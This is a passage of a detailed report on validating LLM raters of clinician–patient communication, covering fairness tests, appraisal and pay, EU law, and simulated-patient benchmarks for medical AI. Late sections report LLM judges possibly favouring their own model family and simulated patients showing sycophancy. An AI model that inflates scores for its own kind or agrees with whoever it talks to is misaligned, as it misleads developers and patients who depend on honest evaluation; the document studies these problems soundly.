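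Models may add their own assumptions. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four students working on a group assignment. The non-autistic characters reported difficulties after 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), LLMs' labels for prejudice against autistic people matched those of biased human annotators better than those of accepting ones. Neither study involved medical visits, but both are reasons to test a model's ratings against autistic patients' own. Other observers' ratings are a doubtful substitute, since *Do you feel me?* cites evidence that non-autistic people recognise autistic people's facial expressions less well.

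### When patients may be prejudiced

Patients' ratings are an unreliable test of fairness if some patients are prejudiced against some clinicians. Suppose that two groups of doctors communicate equally well, but prejudice lowers the second group's average rating from 4.0 to 3.5. An LLM rater that gives both groups 4.0 will look half a point too generous to the second group, while one that gives them 4.0 and 3.5 will look accurate even though it has reproduced the prejudice. The patients' ratings would be the same if the second group did communicate worse, but in that case the first rater would have missed a real problem.

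Experiments can help tell these cases apart. In *The Impact of Physician Race and Sex on Patient Ranking*, Dunn, Pham and colleagues (2023) showed 300 patients pictures of four anaesthetists (a Black man, a white man, a Black woman and a white woman) in random order while the patients listened to a recording. If patients in such an experiment rate the same words lower when they come from one group of doctors, a developer should not adjust the LLM rater to reproduce that gap when its scores will be used to judge doctors.

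### Tests to run

The clinics should repeat their main analysis for each group of patients and clinicians, reporting the share of poor visits that the rater flags, the share of good visits it flags by mistake, and the average gap between its scores and the patients' ratings. They should also check calibration by group, meaning whether patients in every group give the same average rating to visits that the rater gives the same score, such as 4.

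These measures can conflict. Suppose the rater flags 60% of poor visits and 10% of good ones in both groups. If 20% of visits are poor in one group and 10% in the other, 60% of flags will be correct in the first group but only 40% in the second. A coach looking for visits to review may care most about the poor visits the rater misses, but a clinician whose visit is flagged will care how often flags are wrong.

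When the reference ratings come from examiners, each examiner should rate people from every group. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten teachers scored 92 medical students. Differences between the teachers accounted for 52% of the otherwise unexplained variation in communication scores. If one strict teacher had marked most of the second-language speakers, an unbiased LLM rater would have seemed to favour them.

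Matched transcripts test whether the patient's identity itself affects the rating. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of LLMs that prioritise emergency patients, changed a patient's stated sex but kept the name, or swapped the name for another typical of the same sex and race, such as "Keisha" for "Aaliyah". The name swap is a useful control because race and sex can't explain any change it causes. The audit also measured how much the output varied on repeated runs. Such variation might explain some of the changes in *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), where altering the patient's demographic details changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers to medical exam questions.

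The clinics could take 100 transcripts, change only the names, pronouns and any stated ethnicity, and score each version several times. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 100 pairs will give the average difference to within about 0.1 points. Each version should be scored in a separate conversation, especially given the finding stated in the title of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026). Testing for dialect bias would require native speakers of the dialect to rewrite the patient's lines and confirm that the meaning is unchanged.

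A rater can pass this test and still be less accurate for some groups than for others. The rater in the opening example might give a transcript the same score whatever the patient's name, but miss most of the poor visits that second-language speakers had.

### When groups are too small

*Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of LLMs that assess second-language learners. Only nine compared subgroups, none compared dialects, and the median subgroup had 34 people. With 34 people, a correlation of 0.40 has a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.65. Alghamdi and Alghizzi warn that a non-significant difference in samples this small is not evidence of fairness.

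Estimating how many poor visits the rater catches takes far more patients, because only the poor visits count. If the true share is near 50% and one visit in ten is poor, the approximate numbers for each group are:

| Margin of error | Poor visits needed | Total visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±20 percentage points | 24 | 240 |
| ±15 percentage points | 43 | 430 |
| ±10 percentage points | 96 | 960 |

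In the clinics' test of 400 visits, a group that made up a tenth of patients would contribute 40 visits, about four of them poor. The clinics could invite more patients from that group and weight the overall results to correct for this, or pool visits with other clinics that use the same version of the rater. They should be wary of merging different groups to reach a target, because a combined "non-White" category could hide that the rater is too harsh on one group and too generous to another.

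Matched transcripts are still useful for small groups because they require no patient ratings. If a group has too few visits to measure accuracy, the clinics should report it as untested and give the confidence interval. The coach could then choose which of that group's visits to review at random or by the patients' own answers, instead of by the rater's flags.

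## Using the scores on human clinicians

The clinics' coach uses the LLM rater only to choose visits to review. The same scores could go only to the clinician, or count toward her annual appraisal or bonus. Higher-stakes uses require stronger evidence that the scores are accurate, because mistakes do the clinician more harm and she has more reason to tailor what she says to the software.

### Products on offer in late 2026

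The recordings already exist in large numbers. Abridge, which sells AI scribes, projected that its software would support 80 million conversations between clinicians and patients in 2026. Scribes are meant to write notes, but several companies now offer to analyse the conversation too.

Press Ganey, a large American patient-survey company, announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2025. It planned to use Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, to analyse the content and tone of visits alongside patients' survey answers, partly to help clinicians communicate with more empathy. Qualtrics bought the company for $6.75 billion in May 2026 (Qualtrics, 2026). Press Ganey is unusually well placed to test such scores because it also holds the surveys, but its announcement included no figures on how well the analysis matches patients' answers.

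NRC Health (2026), another survey company, has a product for "leader rounding", in which managers visit hospital patients to ask about their care. A phone records the conversation, and software writes it up and evaluates its quality. Three American health systems have piloted it. The company reports more than 60 times as much narrative detail as before, but that doesn't show whether the evaluations are right. Twofold, a scribe vendor, promotes transcripts and analytics as objective data for teaching trainees to communicate. "Objective" is a fair description of a count of interruptions, but not of a score for empathy.

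None of these companies' documents mentions using the scores to set pay. But a manager who has a score for every clinician could do so without any new technology.

### Private feedback and choosing visits

Private feedback needs the least evidence. A doctor who receives a comment that he didn't return to the patient's worry about her sister can read the transcript and decide whether the criticism is fair. For comments on behaviour like this, reasonable agreement with trained observers on the relevant item is enough.

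Comments on how the patient felt are harder to check. The English study found that doctors' ratings of their own visits were practically unrelated to their patients' ratings, so a doctor's own impression is a poor reason to accept or reject a score. The clinics should therefore hold back predictions of how patients felt until testing shows that these predictions correlate with patients' ratings across visits with the same clinician.

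One wrong comment from the rater does little harm, but a consistent preference could do more. Suppose the rater always rewards giving patients room to say more, which was associated with lower patient ratings in the study of responses to emotion. A doctor who followed that advice for a year might raise his score but please his patients less.

Using the scores to choose visits for a coach to review requires testing them against patients' own ratings. With the correlations found so far, most flagged visits would not be among those that patients rated worst. A false alarm takes up some of the coach's time and worries the clinician, but missing a bad visit may do more harm because nobody calls the patient to ask what went wrong. The coach should review a few randomly chosen visits along with the flagged ones, without knowing which are which, because a low score may make an ordinary visit look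 bad. The random visits also give the clinics some idea of what the model misses.

The clinics should also keep the flags out of personnel files. If a manager can look up how often the rater flagged each clinician, the clinics have an appraisal system, and they never tested the rater for that use.

### Measuring the effect of a new tool

A health system may want to know whether a new tool, such as an AI scribe, changes how its clinicians communicate. Random errors in single scores matter less here because the comparison is between large groups of visits. But the tool may affect the score directly. A doctor with a scribe may describe the examination and plan aloud so that the software picks them up, and an LLM rater could give a higher score for the fuller explanation even if patients noticed no improvement.

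Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) avoided this problem by keeping the patient survey as the outcome. In the original two-month trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, which began in November 2024, they randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that burnout scores improved by about 7% with the scribes, relative to the control group.

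The follow-up analysis tests whether patients noticed any difference. Its protocol, UCLA's *Evaluation of Patient Experience in Ambient AI Scribe Encounters* (2025), combines the two scribe groups and compares their scores on the four CAHPS communication items with the control group's. The comparison adjusts for each doctor's earlier scores and other factors, including the patient's age, sex, ethnicity, education and health. The team chose the outcomes and the method before seeing the survey data, so it could not pick the measure with the best result.

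The 36,235 eligible visits yielded only 749 surveys, or about three per doctor. If doctors account for 5% of the variation in ratings, an average of three surveys has a reliability of 0.14, which is too low to judge an individual doctor. The surveys may still be enough to compare the groups. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and two-thirds of the surveys come from the scribe groups, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.3 points out of 100, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

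An LLM rater could not simply have scored the other 35,000 or so visits, because the control group had no scribe and so no transcripts.

Patients could answer the survey up to six months after the visit, and if the form used the usual six-month wording, some answers will also cover visits outside the trial. Doctors had to ask patients for permission to record, so the result will combine any change in the doctor's attention with the effect of being recorded. ISRCTN lists the study as completed but gives no results, and the team does not appear to have published any.

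Other studies that asked patients have mostly found no change. Mieso (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on Ambient AI*, analysed about 50,000 surveys at Stanford and found no significant association between scribe use and patients' likelihood of recommending the service. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe saved 42.7 seconds of documentation per consultation, but neither patients nor doctors perceived better communication. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also reports no change in satisfaction.

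The exception comes from a network of emergency departments. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 82.0% of visits with a scribe received the top score for listening, compared with 76.6% of visits without one. Likelihood to recommend didn't differ significantly. Staffing and crowding may explain part of the gap, but the result is a reason to ask patients specifically about communication, as *Beyond Time Saved* recommends, using either the CAT or the CAHPS items.

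### Appraisal and pay

An appraisal depends on comparing clinicians, so the rater's scores need to have a high between-clinician correlation with patients' ratings, and its errors need to be similar for every group of clinicians. Clinics would also have to adjust for the kind of visit, because a cancer specialist who often gives bad news could get lower scores than a dermatologist who communicates no better.

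Even a good correlation would put many clinicians in the wrong place. Suppose the clinics pay a bonus to the 20 of their 40 clinicians with the highest average LLM scores. If the scores and the patients' ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution, the share of clinicians who fall in the same half on both measures is

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. At a correlation of 0.75 the share is 0.77, so about nine of the 40 would be in the wrong half. Four or five of them would lose a bonus that their patients' ratings would have earned them. At 0.40, about 15 would be in the wrong half. The figure of 0.75 is what GPT-4o achieved for the 12 breast surgeons, but that was against trained observers, not patients.

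In the United States, patient surveys already affect payments to whole hospitals. According to slides by Hays, a CAHPS researcher, the hospital survey made up 30% of a hospital's total score in the value-based purchasing programme in 2014. A hospital's average draws on far more patients than one doctor's does, and errors in it don't fall on a single person's salary.

A clinician who gets a poor appraisal should be able to see the passages behind it and appeal to someone who can overturn it. This matters to patients too, since an error could drive away a doctor they trust or protect one who dismisses them. Tying the scores to pay after only an ordinary validation study would be premature, because the clinicians in that study had nothing to gain from a high score. Clinics would have to compare the model's scores with patients' ratings again after the incentive began.

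### How clinicians could raise their scores

A doctor can learn to say "That must be difficult" after every symptom and to ask "What questions do you have?" while leaving the room. The transcript records both phrases but doesn't show that the doctor is leaving. Human raters can be misled in the same way, as Stewart and colleagues suspected. Software makes the problem worse if clinicians can see a score after every visit and learn which phrases raise it.

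The clinics could easily overlook this. Suppose half of the clinicians adopt stock phrases that raise the LLM's scores by one standard deviation and have no effect on patients' ratings. If the correlation with patients' ratings was 0.40 before, it falls only to 0.36 (0.40 ÷ √1.25), a drop that could be mistaken for chance. But if the scores are bell-shaped, about 87% of the lowest-scoring tenth of visits are now with clinicians who don't use the phrases, even though patients rated the two groups equally.

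Before launch, a developer can add a few stock phrases to 100 transcripts, changing nothing else, and see how far the scores rise. The rubric can also give credit only for replies that respond to something the patient said. After launch, the most useful warning sign is a rise in a clinician's scores while her patients' ratings stay the same. If both rise, she has improved, even if she did it for the bonus.

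Clinicians can also choose which visits to record. In the general-practice study, some consultations went unrecorded because the doctor forgot to switch the scribe on. Suppose a doctor averages 4.0, but one visit in ten scores 2. If he deliberately leaves the scribe off for those visits and says he forgot, his average rises to 4.2. The clinics should therefore track the share of each clinician's visits that go unrecorded, and survey those patients as well.

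Some effects on the visit would not show in the score. A doctor who spends two more minutes on scripted sympathy has less time for a question about side effects, and may soften a warning the patient needs to hear. Junewicz (2015) argues that the most troubling effect of satisfaction surveys may be their influence on how health professionals behave. Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* gives inappropriate prescriptions for opioids and antibiotics as possible examples. An LLM rater that scores only communication should encourage such prescribing less than a satisfaction survey does. But a model trained to predict satisfaction could learn to give higher scores for prescribing, since a prescription was the strongest predictor of satisfaction in the telemedicine study.

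### Whether satisfied patients get better care

The best-known evidence that they may not is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which used a national American survey of 51,946 adults from 2000 to 2007 and tracked deaths in a subsample of about 36,000. Its measure of satisfaction combined the four CAHPS communication questions with an overall rating of care, so it is close to what an LLM rater of communication would try to predict.

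Fenton and colleagues compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied. The most satisfied had slightly lower odds of an emergency visit but 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Their total spending was 8.8% higher and their prescription drug spending 9.1% higher. Their risk of death was 26% higher, with a confidence interval from 5% to 53%.

One explanation is that doctors please patients by giving them tests and treatments they don't need, some of which do harm. This is hard to believe because, as Sirovich (2012) pointed out in a response, the effect on deaths far exceeded the effects on more immediate outcomes such as hospital admission. If unnecessary treatment were the cause, the differences in treatment should probably have been larger. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) suggested methodological reasons why the findings on admissions,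 spending and deaths might all be spurious. Serious illness could also produce the pattern, because very ill people see their doctors often, may get more attention from them, and are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for patients' health, but survey answers measure the severity of an illness only roughly.

In the Ontario study, patients who saw their visits as patient-centred had fewer tests and referrals afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that satisfaction generally comes from extra treatment. Both studies were observational, so neither shows that raising a doctor's communication score would improve or damage patients' health. A health system that rewards high scores should therefore track prescribing, tests and admissions separately. Hays likewise describes CAHPS as a complement to measures of technical quality.

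### Reusing recordings made for notes

A patient who agrees to let a scribe help her doctor write a note has not necessarily agreed to let the recording be used in the doctor's appraisal. UChicago Medicine's *AI in the exam room* promises that recordings are used only to produce notes and that the hospital never keeps them for more than a week. A hospital that had made this promise could not fairly score the visits, even if it did so before deleting the recordings.

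Consent given in the consulting room may also be weaker than it looks. NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) responds to a patient who agreed to a scribe when the doctor asked, and later felt "a little freaked out". Patients may find it even harder to refuse if they think the doctor's appraisal depends on their answer. Someone other than the clinician should therefore ask about scoring separately, and patients who refuse it should still be able to have the scribe. Clinics would have to go back to patients for consent to score old recordings.

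The clinician is also recorded, and may not feel free to refuse an employer. Deleting the recording promptly protects the privacy of both patient and clinician, but it can leave the clinician unable to challenge a low score. The finished note omits much of the conversation, so it can't replace the recording in a review. The clinics could complete any review before the deletion date, or ask both the patient and the clinician for permission to keep a disputed recording longer.

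### European rules on emotion and evaluation at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to CMS (2026), the ban has been enforceable since 2 February 2025. The Act separately classes AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, which allows its use but requires, for example, accuracy and human oversight.

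Whether the ban applies depends largely on the input. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include the voice, the face and the way a person types. The ban does not cover inferring emotion from written text. In *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis*, Genesys takes the same view of its call-centre software, which analyses the language used. A rater that reads only a transcript is therefore probably outside the ban. This is not certain, because the Commission's example is a written article, while a transcript is made from a recording of someone's voice.

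The rules would apply differently to a rater that inferred impatience from a doctor's tone of voice. The Commission considers it a clear breach for a call centre to track its employees' anger by voice, and calling the result an "attitude" instead of an emotion makes no difference. It makes an exception for personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff and can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. Students can also use such systems in role-play if the results don't count towards their marks. An audio-based rater could therefore be lawful for private feedback but unlawful if a manager used it for appraisal.

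The law is less clear when the software infers the patient's emotions. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover systems used on patients during an examination, but it holds those who use them responsible for ensuring that employees don't suffer as a result. A hospital that marked a doctor down because the patient's voice sounded distressed might not meet that condition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is also unclear whether the ban covers a transcription tool that can infer emotions as a secondary function.

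Text-only scoring can still be high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate workers or assess students' learning. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing that already applied, so the emotion ban remains in place.

Adding a human reviewer will not take an appraisal tool out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not yet final, base the classification on the system's intended purpose. They also treat components that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a vendor could not avoid the high-risk category by selling the transcription, the scoring and the manager's dashboard separately. The Act exempts some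 tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and scoring a named doctor's performance across many visits probably counts as profiling.

Data-protection law also applies, whether or not the input is biometric. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data-protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, and required the bank to balance its interests against those of its employees in a separate assessment because of their subordinate position. A hospital that scores its doctors from transcripts is also processing their personal data, and should expect to justify that processing in a similar way.

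## Using the scores to test patient-facing medical AI

Developers also use LLM raters to test AI systems that talk to patients. They can't recruit hundreds of patients every time they change a model, so in many tests one AI plays the patient and another scores the conversation for qualities such as empathy or respect. The scores can look like patient feedback even though no patient took part.

### Tests without patients

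*AIPatient Arena* uses the hospital records of 437 adults who had been in intensive care in Boston. An LLM plays the patient and answers questions using facts from the record. The AI being tested plays the doctor, asks one question at a time for up to 15 turns, and then gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. GPT-5 checks the conversation for listed failures, such as repetitive questions or lack of empathy, and deducts points for each.

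*AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) bases its simulated patients on medical exam questions instead of patient records. GPT-4o turns multiple-choice questions into patient profiles, inventing plausible details where the question gives none, such as family history. GPT-4o then plays the patient and rates the doctor's empathy from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation.

*DischargeSim* tests how well an AI explains instructions to patients leaving hospital. The AI talks to simulated patients who differ in education, health knowledge and emotional style (neutral, anxious or evasive). DeepSeek-V3 judges the conversation, and the simulated patient takes a ten-question exam on the instructions.

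AutoMedic's overall metric is called "CARE", for conversational efficiency and strategy, accuracy, robustness and empathy, and is easily confused with the unrelated CARE Measure that patients fill in. When the AI's final answer is correct, its efficiency score is 100 divided by its average number of words per turn, which is 4 points at 25 words and 2 points at 50. Adding a kind sentence to every turn would therefore lower the efficiency score.

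Oh and colleagues describe OpenAI's HealthBench as a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations, with detailed scoring criteria developed with physicians. They object that such benchmarks often have the model respond to a fixed conversation instead of leading a live one. *AIPatient Arena* lists HealthBench's priorities as safety, clarity, appropriate escalation and judgement in context. Although patients also care about clarity, physicians decide what counts as clear in HealthBench.

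### How the developers checked their raters

The communication scores that GPT-5 gave as the evaluator in *AIPatient Arena* barely differed between consultations. In a check on 120 consultations, the middle half of the scores for Google's MedGemma spanned as little as 0.026 points on a five-point scale, and for Claude Sonnet 4 as little as 0.082. Such small differences are little help in identifying consultations that patients would have disliked. The scores may still distinguish between models, since average scores for questioning skills ranged from 4.43 to 4.99 across the 12 models. But a model can score well on average and still have frequent faults. GPT-5.5 scored 4.59 for ethical and professional conduct, the category that includes empathy, although the evaluator recorded a lack of empathy in 33.5% of its consultations.

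Five medical experts checked the scoring, and their median rating was above 4.20 out of 5 for every model and every dimension. The paper describes these both as satisfaction scores and as ratings of the consultations. If the experts were rating the consultations, they disagreed sharply with GPT-5 about how thoroughly the AI doctors gathered information, since GPT-5's average scores on that dimension for the same four models were only 2.42 to 3.02 in the main test. If they were rating GPT-5's scoring, they were approving scores they had been shown, which is easier than scoring a consultation from scratch. The developers list a formal analysis of agreement as future work.

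Scores on the eight dimensions were also almost unrelated to one another, with every correlation below 0.13, whereas real patients' answers to separate questions mostly rise and fall together. The developers conclude that each dimension captures something distinct, but scores that hardly vary, or vary mostly by chance, would also have low correlations. Running the evaluator several times on the same transcripts would show how much of the variation is chance.

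To check AutoMedic, four medical professionals rated 30 simulated consultations without knowing which model had played the doctor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 an average of 2.93 out of 3 for empathy and Llama 3 an average of 2.37. GPT-4o's ratings put the two models in the same order, but with only two models this would happen by chance half the time. The professionals agreed closely with one another, so Oh and colleagues had good human ratings of each conversation, but they compared only the averages. Correlating GPT-4o's ratings with the professionals' across the 15 conversations for each model would have been a much better test.

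*DischargeSim* has the most informative check of the three. When choosing between pairs of AI outputs, the LLM judge agreed with the experts less closely (kappa 0.591) than the nurse and the physician agreed with each other (0.715). But there were only 49 cases, and the reported percentages correspond to agreement on 39 of them for the judge and 42 for the two clinicians. The confidence interval for the judge's agreement rate is about 66% to 89%, so the judge could be as good as a second clinician or clearly worse. The check also doesn't show whether either output was good enough for a patient, because the judge only chose the better of the two.

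Clinicians can agree so little with each other that matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that an AI examiner is reliable. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 play the patient, the doctor and the examiner in four children's health scenarios. The average kappa between the AI examiner and each of three clinicians was 0.39, slightly higher than the 0.33 between the clinicians themselves. In a scenario about self-harm, one clinician gave the AI doctor a clear pass, another a borderline grade and the third a clear fail.

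### Comparisons with human clinicians

The claim that chatbots are more empathic than clinicians rests mainly on human raters who were not the patients themselves. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, of which 13 found significantly higher empathy ratings for AI. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. Across the 13 studies whose data could be pooled, the average difference was 0.87 standard deviations in favour of the chatbots (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

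All the raters were observers, such as clinicians, students, laypeople or patients reading replies to somebody else. They judged only text, even in a trial where patients had heard the AI's replies aloud. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated methods, most often a single question about empathy. Only two studies used replies that clinicians wrote to their own patients with access to their records, and several others used answers that doctors had posted on public forums. A busy, unpaid doctor answering a stranger may write less warmly than in a consultation.

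The results also varied widely. Maida (2024), the only study to use the CARE Measure, had patients act as proxy raters and found a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Ayers (2023), which used doctors' answers from Reddit, found a difference of 1.91. One study can't show that the better questionnaire caused the smaller difference, but its result is a reason to doubt that the average applies to any particular clinic. All the pooled results come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old.

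*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference of 1.02 standard deviations. This is weak confirmation because it comes from only four studies, and the two reviews cover some of the same research. Richter and colleagues found no randomised trials of the effect on communication.

### When patients and clinicians rate the same output

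Patients and clinicians sometimes disagree about whether an AI's answer is better than a human's. In Xu's 2024 study of questions about lupus, which Howcroft and colleagues tabulate, rheumatologists rated GPT-4's Chinese answers significantly more empathic than human ones, by 0.48 points out of 10, while patients with lupus saw no significant difference (0.18). For English answers, the patients favoured GPT-4 by 1.32 points and the rheumatologists saw little difference (0.13). A developer who asked only the rheumatologists would have misjudged the patients' views in both languages.

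Expert and patient ratings can also favor the same side by very different margins. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine*, had 12 volunteers play emergency patients. Each consulted ChatGPT (GPT-4) and a doctor by text through a moderator, without knowing which was which. A professor of emergency medicine who read the conversations gave ChatGPT 4.50 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors 1.75. The volunteers rated how far each consultation had eased their concerns, giving ChatGPT 4.33 and the doctors 3.58. The gap was more than four standard deviations for the professor but only 0.9 for the volunteers. The professor and the volunteers were answering different questions, and one professor's standards may be unusual. Even so, using the professor's scores to estimate how well ChatGPT reassured people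 would have greatly exaggerated its advantage over the doctors.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han asked eight cardiologists and ten parents of children with heart disease to rate 50 AI summaries of intensive care notes. The parents' average ratings on three questions about helpfulness were 3.25 to 3.36 out of 4, while the cardiologists' average was 2.97. The parents were reading about other people's children, so they were less frightened than the families the summaries were meant for.

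Parents also rated the summaries 3.36 out of 4 for readability, although the prompt had asked for text suited to ages 11 to 14 and the summaries were at about the level of a 15- or 16-year-old. People may find a text clear and still misunderstand it. *DischargeSim* also found that higher-rated communication did not always lead to much better understanding in its simulated patients. GPT-4o scored 4.16 for human-centred communication and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 3.47, but their patients answered 71.9% and 71.0% of the exam questions correctly.

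People may prefer an AI's answers and still not want an AI as their carer. In Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, 150 members of the public and 23 therapists rated LLM answers to mental health questions as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers. About three-quarters of the public participants still preferred to take such questions to a human therapist, and most of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend an LLM for the kind of advice given in therapy.

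### Trials with actors and real patients

Google's AMIE, a medical AI that takes a patient's history by text chat, has had unusually thorough tests with people. In earlier studies, trained actors played the patients, and AMIE performed about as well as primary care doctors and in some respects better. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and the doctor received the transcript and a summary. Patients rated the conversation with three instruments, including the General Medical Council's patient questionnaire, and reported high satisfaction.

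The trial shows that real patients can rate a medical AI, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they would prefer the AI to a doctor. A physician watched every chat and spoke to the patient straight afterwards to answer questions and correct any mistakes. Patients filled in the questionnaire after that conversation, so some of their satisfaction may have been with the physician. The trial excluded people whose main language wasn't English and people who had only a phone to chat on, and AMIE might have worked less well for both groups.

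The data could still be useful for testing LLM raters. Three clinicians who did not treat the patients also rated the quality of the same 100 conversations. If the patients' consent allows it, Brodeur and colleagues could run an LLM rater on the transcripts and separately report how its scores correlate with the patients' answers and with the clinicians' ratings. AMIE is built on Google's Gemini, so a rater from another company would be better.

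### Raters that favour their own style

GPT-5 judged itself and its successor in *AIPatient Arena*, and GPT-4o rated its own performance as a doctor in AutoMedic. If a model gives higher scores to writing that resembles its own, such a test will favour models from the same family as the judge.

GPT-5 ranked GPT-5.5 first and itself second overall. For diagnostic accuracy and reasoning, it gave them 3.55 and 3.37 but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 3.04, although Claude's final diagnoses matched the records slightly more often (62.4%, against 61.1% and 61.5%). The GPT models may have reasoned better, or GPT-5 may favour reasoning like its own. GPT-5 rated its own family worse on empathy, recording a lack of it in about a third of GPT-5's and GPT-5.5's consultations but in only 4.8% of Claude's. In AutoMedic, GPT-4o likewise gave Claude higher empathy scores than itself. Bias could still be present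 in both cases, because nobody knows what scores a neutral judge would have given.

*DischargeSim* avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by using a DeepSeek model as the judge and including no DeepSeek models among the 18 it tested. A developer can go further by comparing the judge's scores with patients' ratings. Suppose a judge gives its own family's AI 4.6 and a rival 4.2. If patients give them 4.4 and 4.0, the judge scores both 0.2 points too high and the comparison is still fair. If patients give both 4.2, the AI's whole 0.4-point lead comes from the judge's error.

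A similar problem arises when developers use the same rubric to build a system and to judge it. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, gave an AI hearing specialist 19 rules learned from feedback on a 21-item rubric. Human raters then used that rubric to compare the AI with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated cases. The AI's communication score was higher in 98% of cases, by an average of 1.53 points out of 5. The raters didn't know which transcripts came from the AI, but some of the AI's rules correspond directly to items on the raters' form, such as checking understanding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the source doesn't solve this problem. They also never checked their automated evaluator against human ratings.

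### Longer answers

AI replies are usually longer than clinicians' replies, and length may account for part of the AI replies' higher scores. In a 2024 study by Soroudi of questions about breast reconstruction, medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers significantly more empathic than the clinicians' answers, but its brief answers did not differ significantly from the clinicians' in empathy. Howcroft and colleagues describe this as one of two studies in which limiting the length reduced perceived empathy.

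The mental health study fits this pattern. Its effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen answer from ChatGPT was longer than one from a therapist about 98% of the time. The figure was similar for Llama but only 83% for Gemini, whose answers the public rated lower than ChatGPT's. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint. Wang and colleagues also found that the public rated the LLMs' answers as clearer, although a standard readability formula rated the therapists' answers as easier to read.

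A longer answer may deserve a higher score, because it has room to acknowledge a worry and explain the next step, and a patient may value both. But a frightened patient might read only the first few lines, while a paid rater or an LLM reads everything. A developer can ask the AI for answers of the same length as the clinicians' and see how much of its lead remains. To test the rater, the developer can pad some answers with polite repetition and check whether they get higher scores for length alone.

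### Simulated patients who never take offence

A simulated patient may be too cooperative to test an AI's communication properly. In the self-harm scenario, when the AI doctor asked what had happened, the simulated girl immediately described an argument with her boyfriend, explained how she had cut herself and expressed regret. The human assessors pointed out that real patients often hesitate, but the AI doctor never had to earn her trust. Clinicians also found that the simulated patients changed their minds more easily than real ones. Saggar and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with whoever they are talking to.

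The three expert patients in the study judged the simulated patient authentic in 10 of 12 assessments, compared with 6 of 12 for the three clinicians. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may play difficult patients better. However, a model that agrees too readily is a poor rater, and AutoMedic uses the same model to play the patient and then rate the doctor.

When patients in *AIPatient Arena* gave vague or uncertain answers, most of the AI doctors failed to follow them up in about 90% or more of consultations. A simulated patient can simply answer the next question, but a real patient who says "I'm not sure, it comes and goes" and is immediately asked about allergies may feel brushed aside and say less from then on.

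Developers can test for this before using a simulator. They could add a dismissive remark or an interruption to the AI doctor's side of some conversations and check whether the simulated patient becomes less open and gives a lower rating. They could also ask people with the condition to talk to the AI doctor in some of the same scenarios. In the psychiatric intake study, the scores from human-played and simulated patients were only loosely related, so the choice of patient can change which scenarios seem to go well.

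### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

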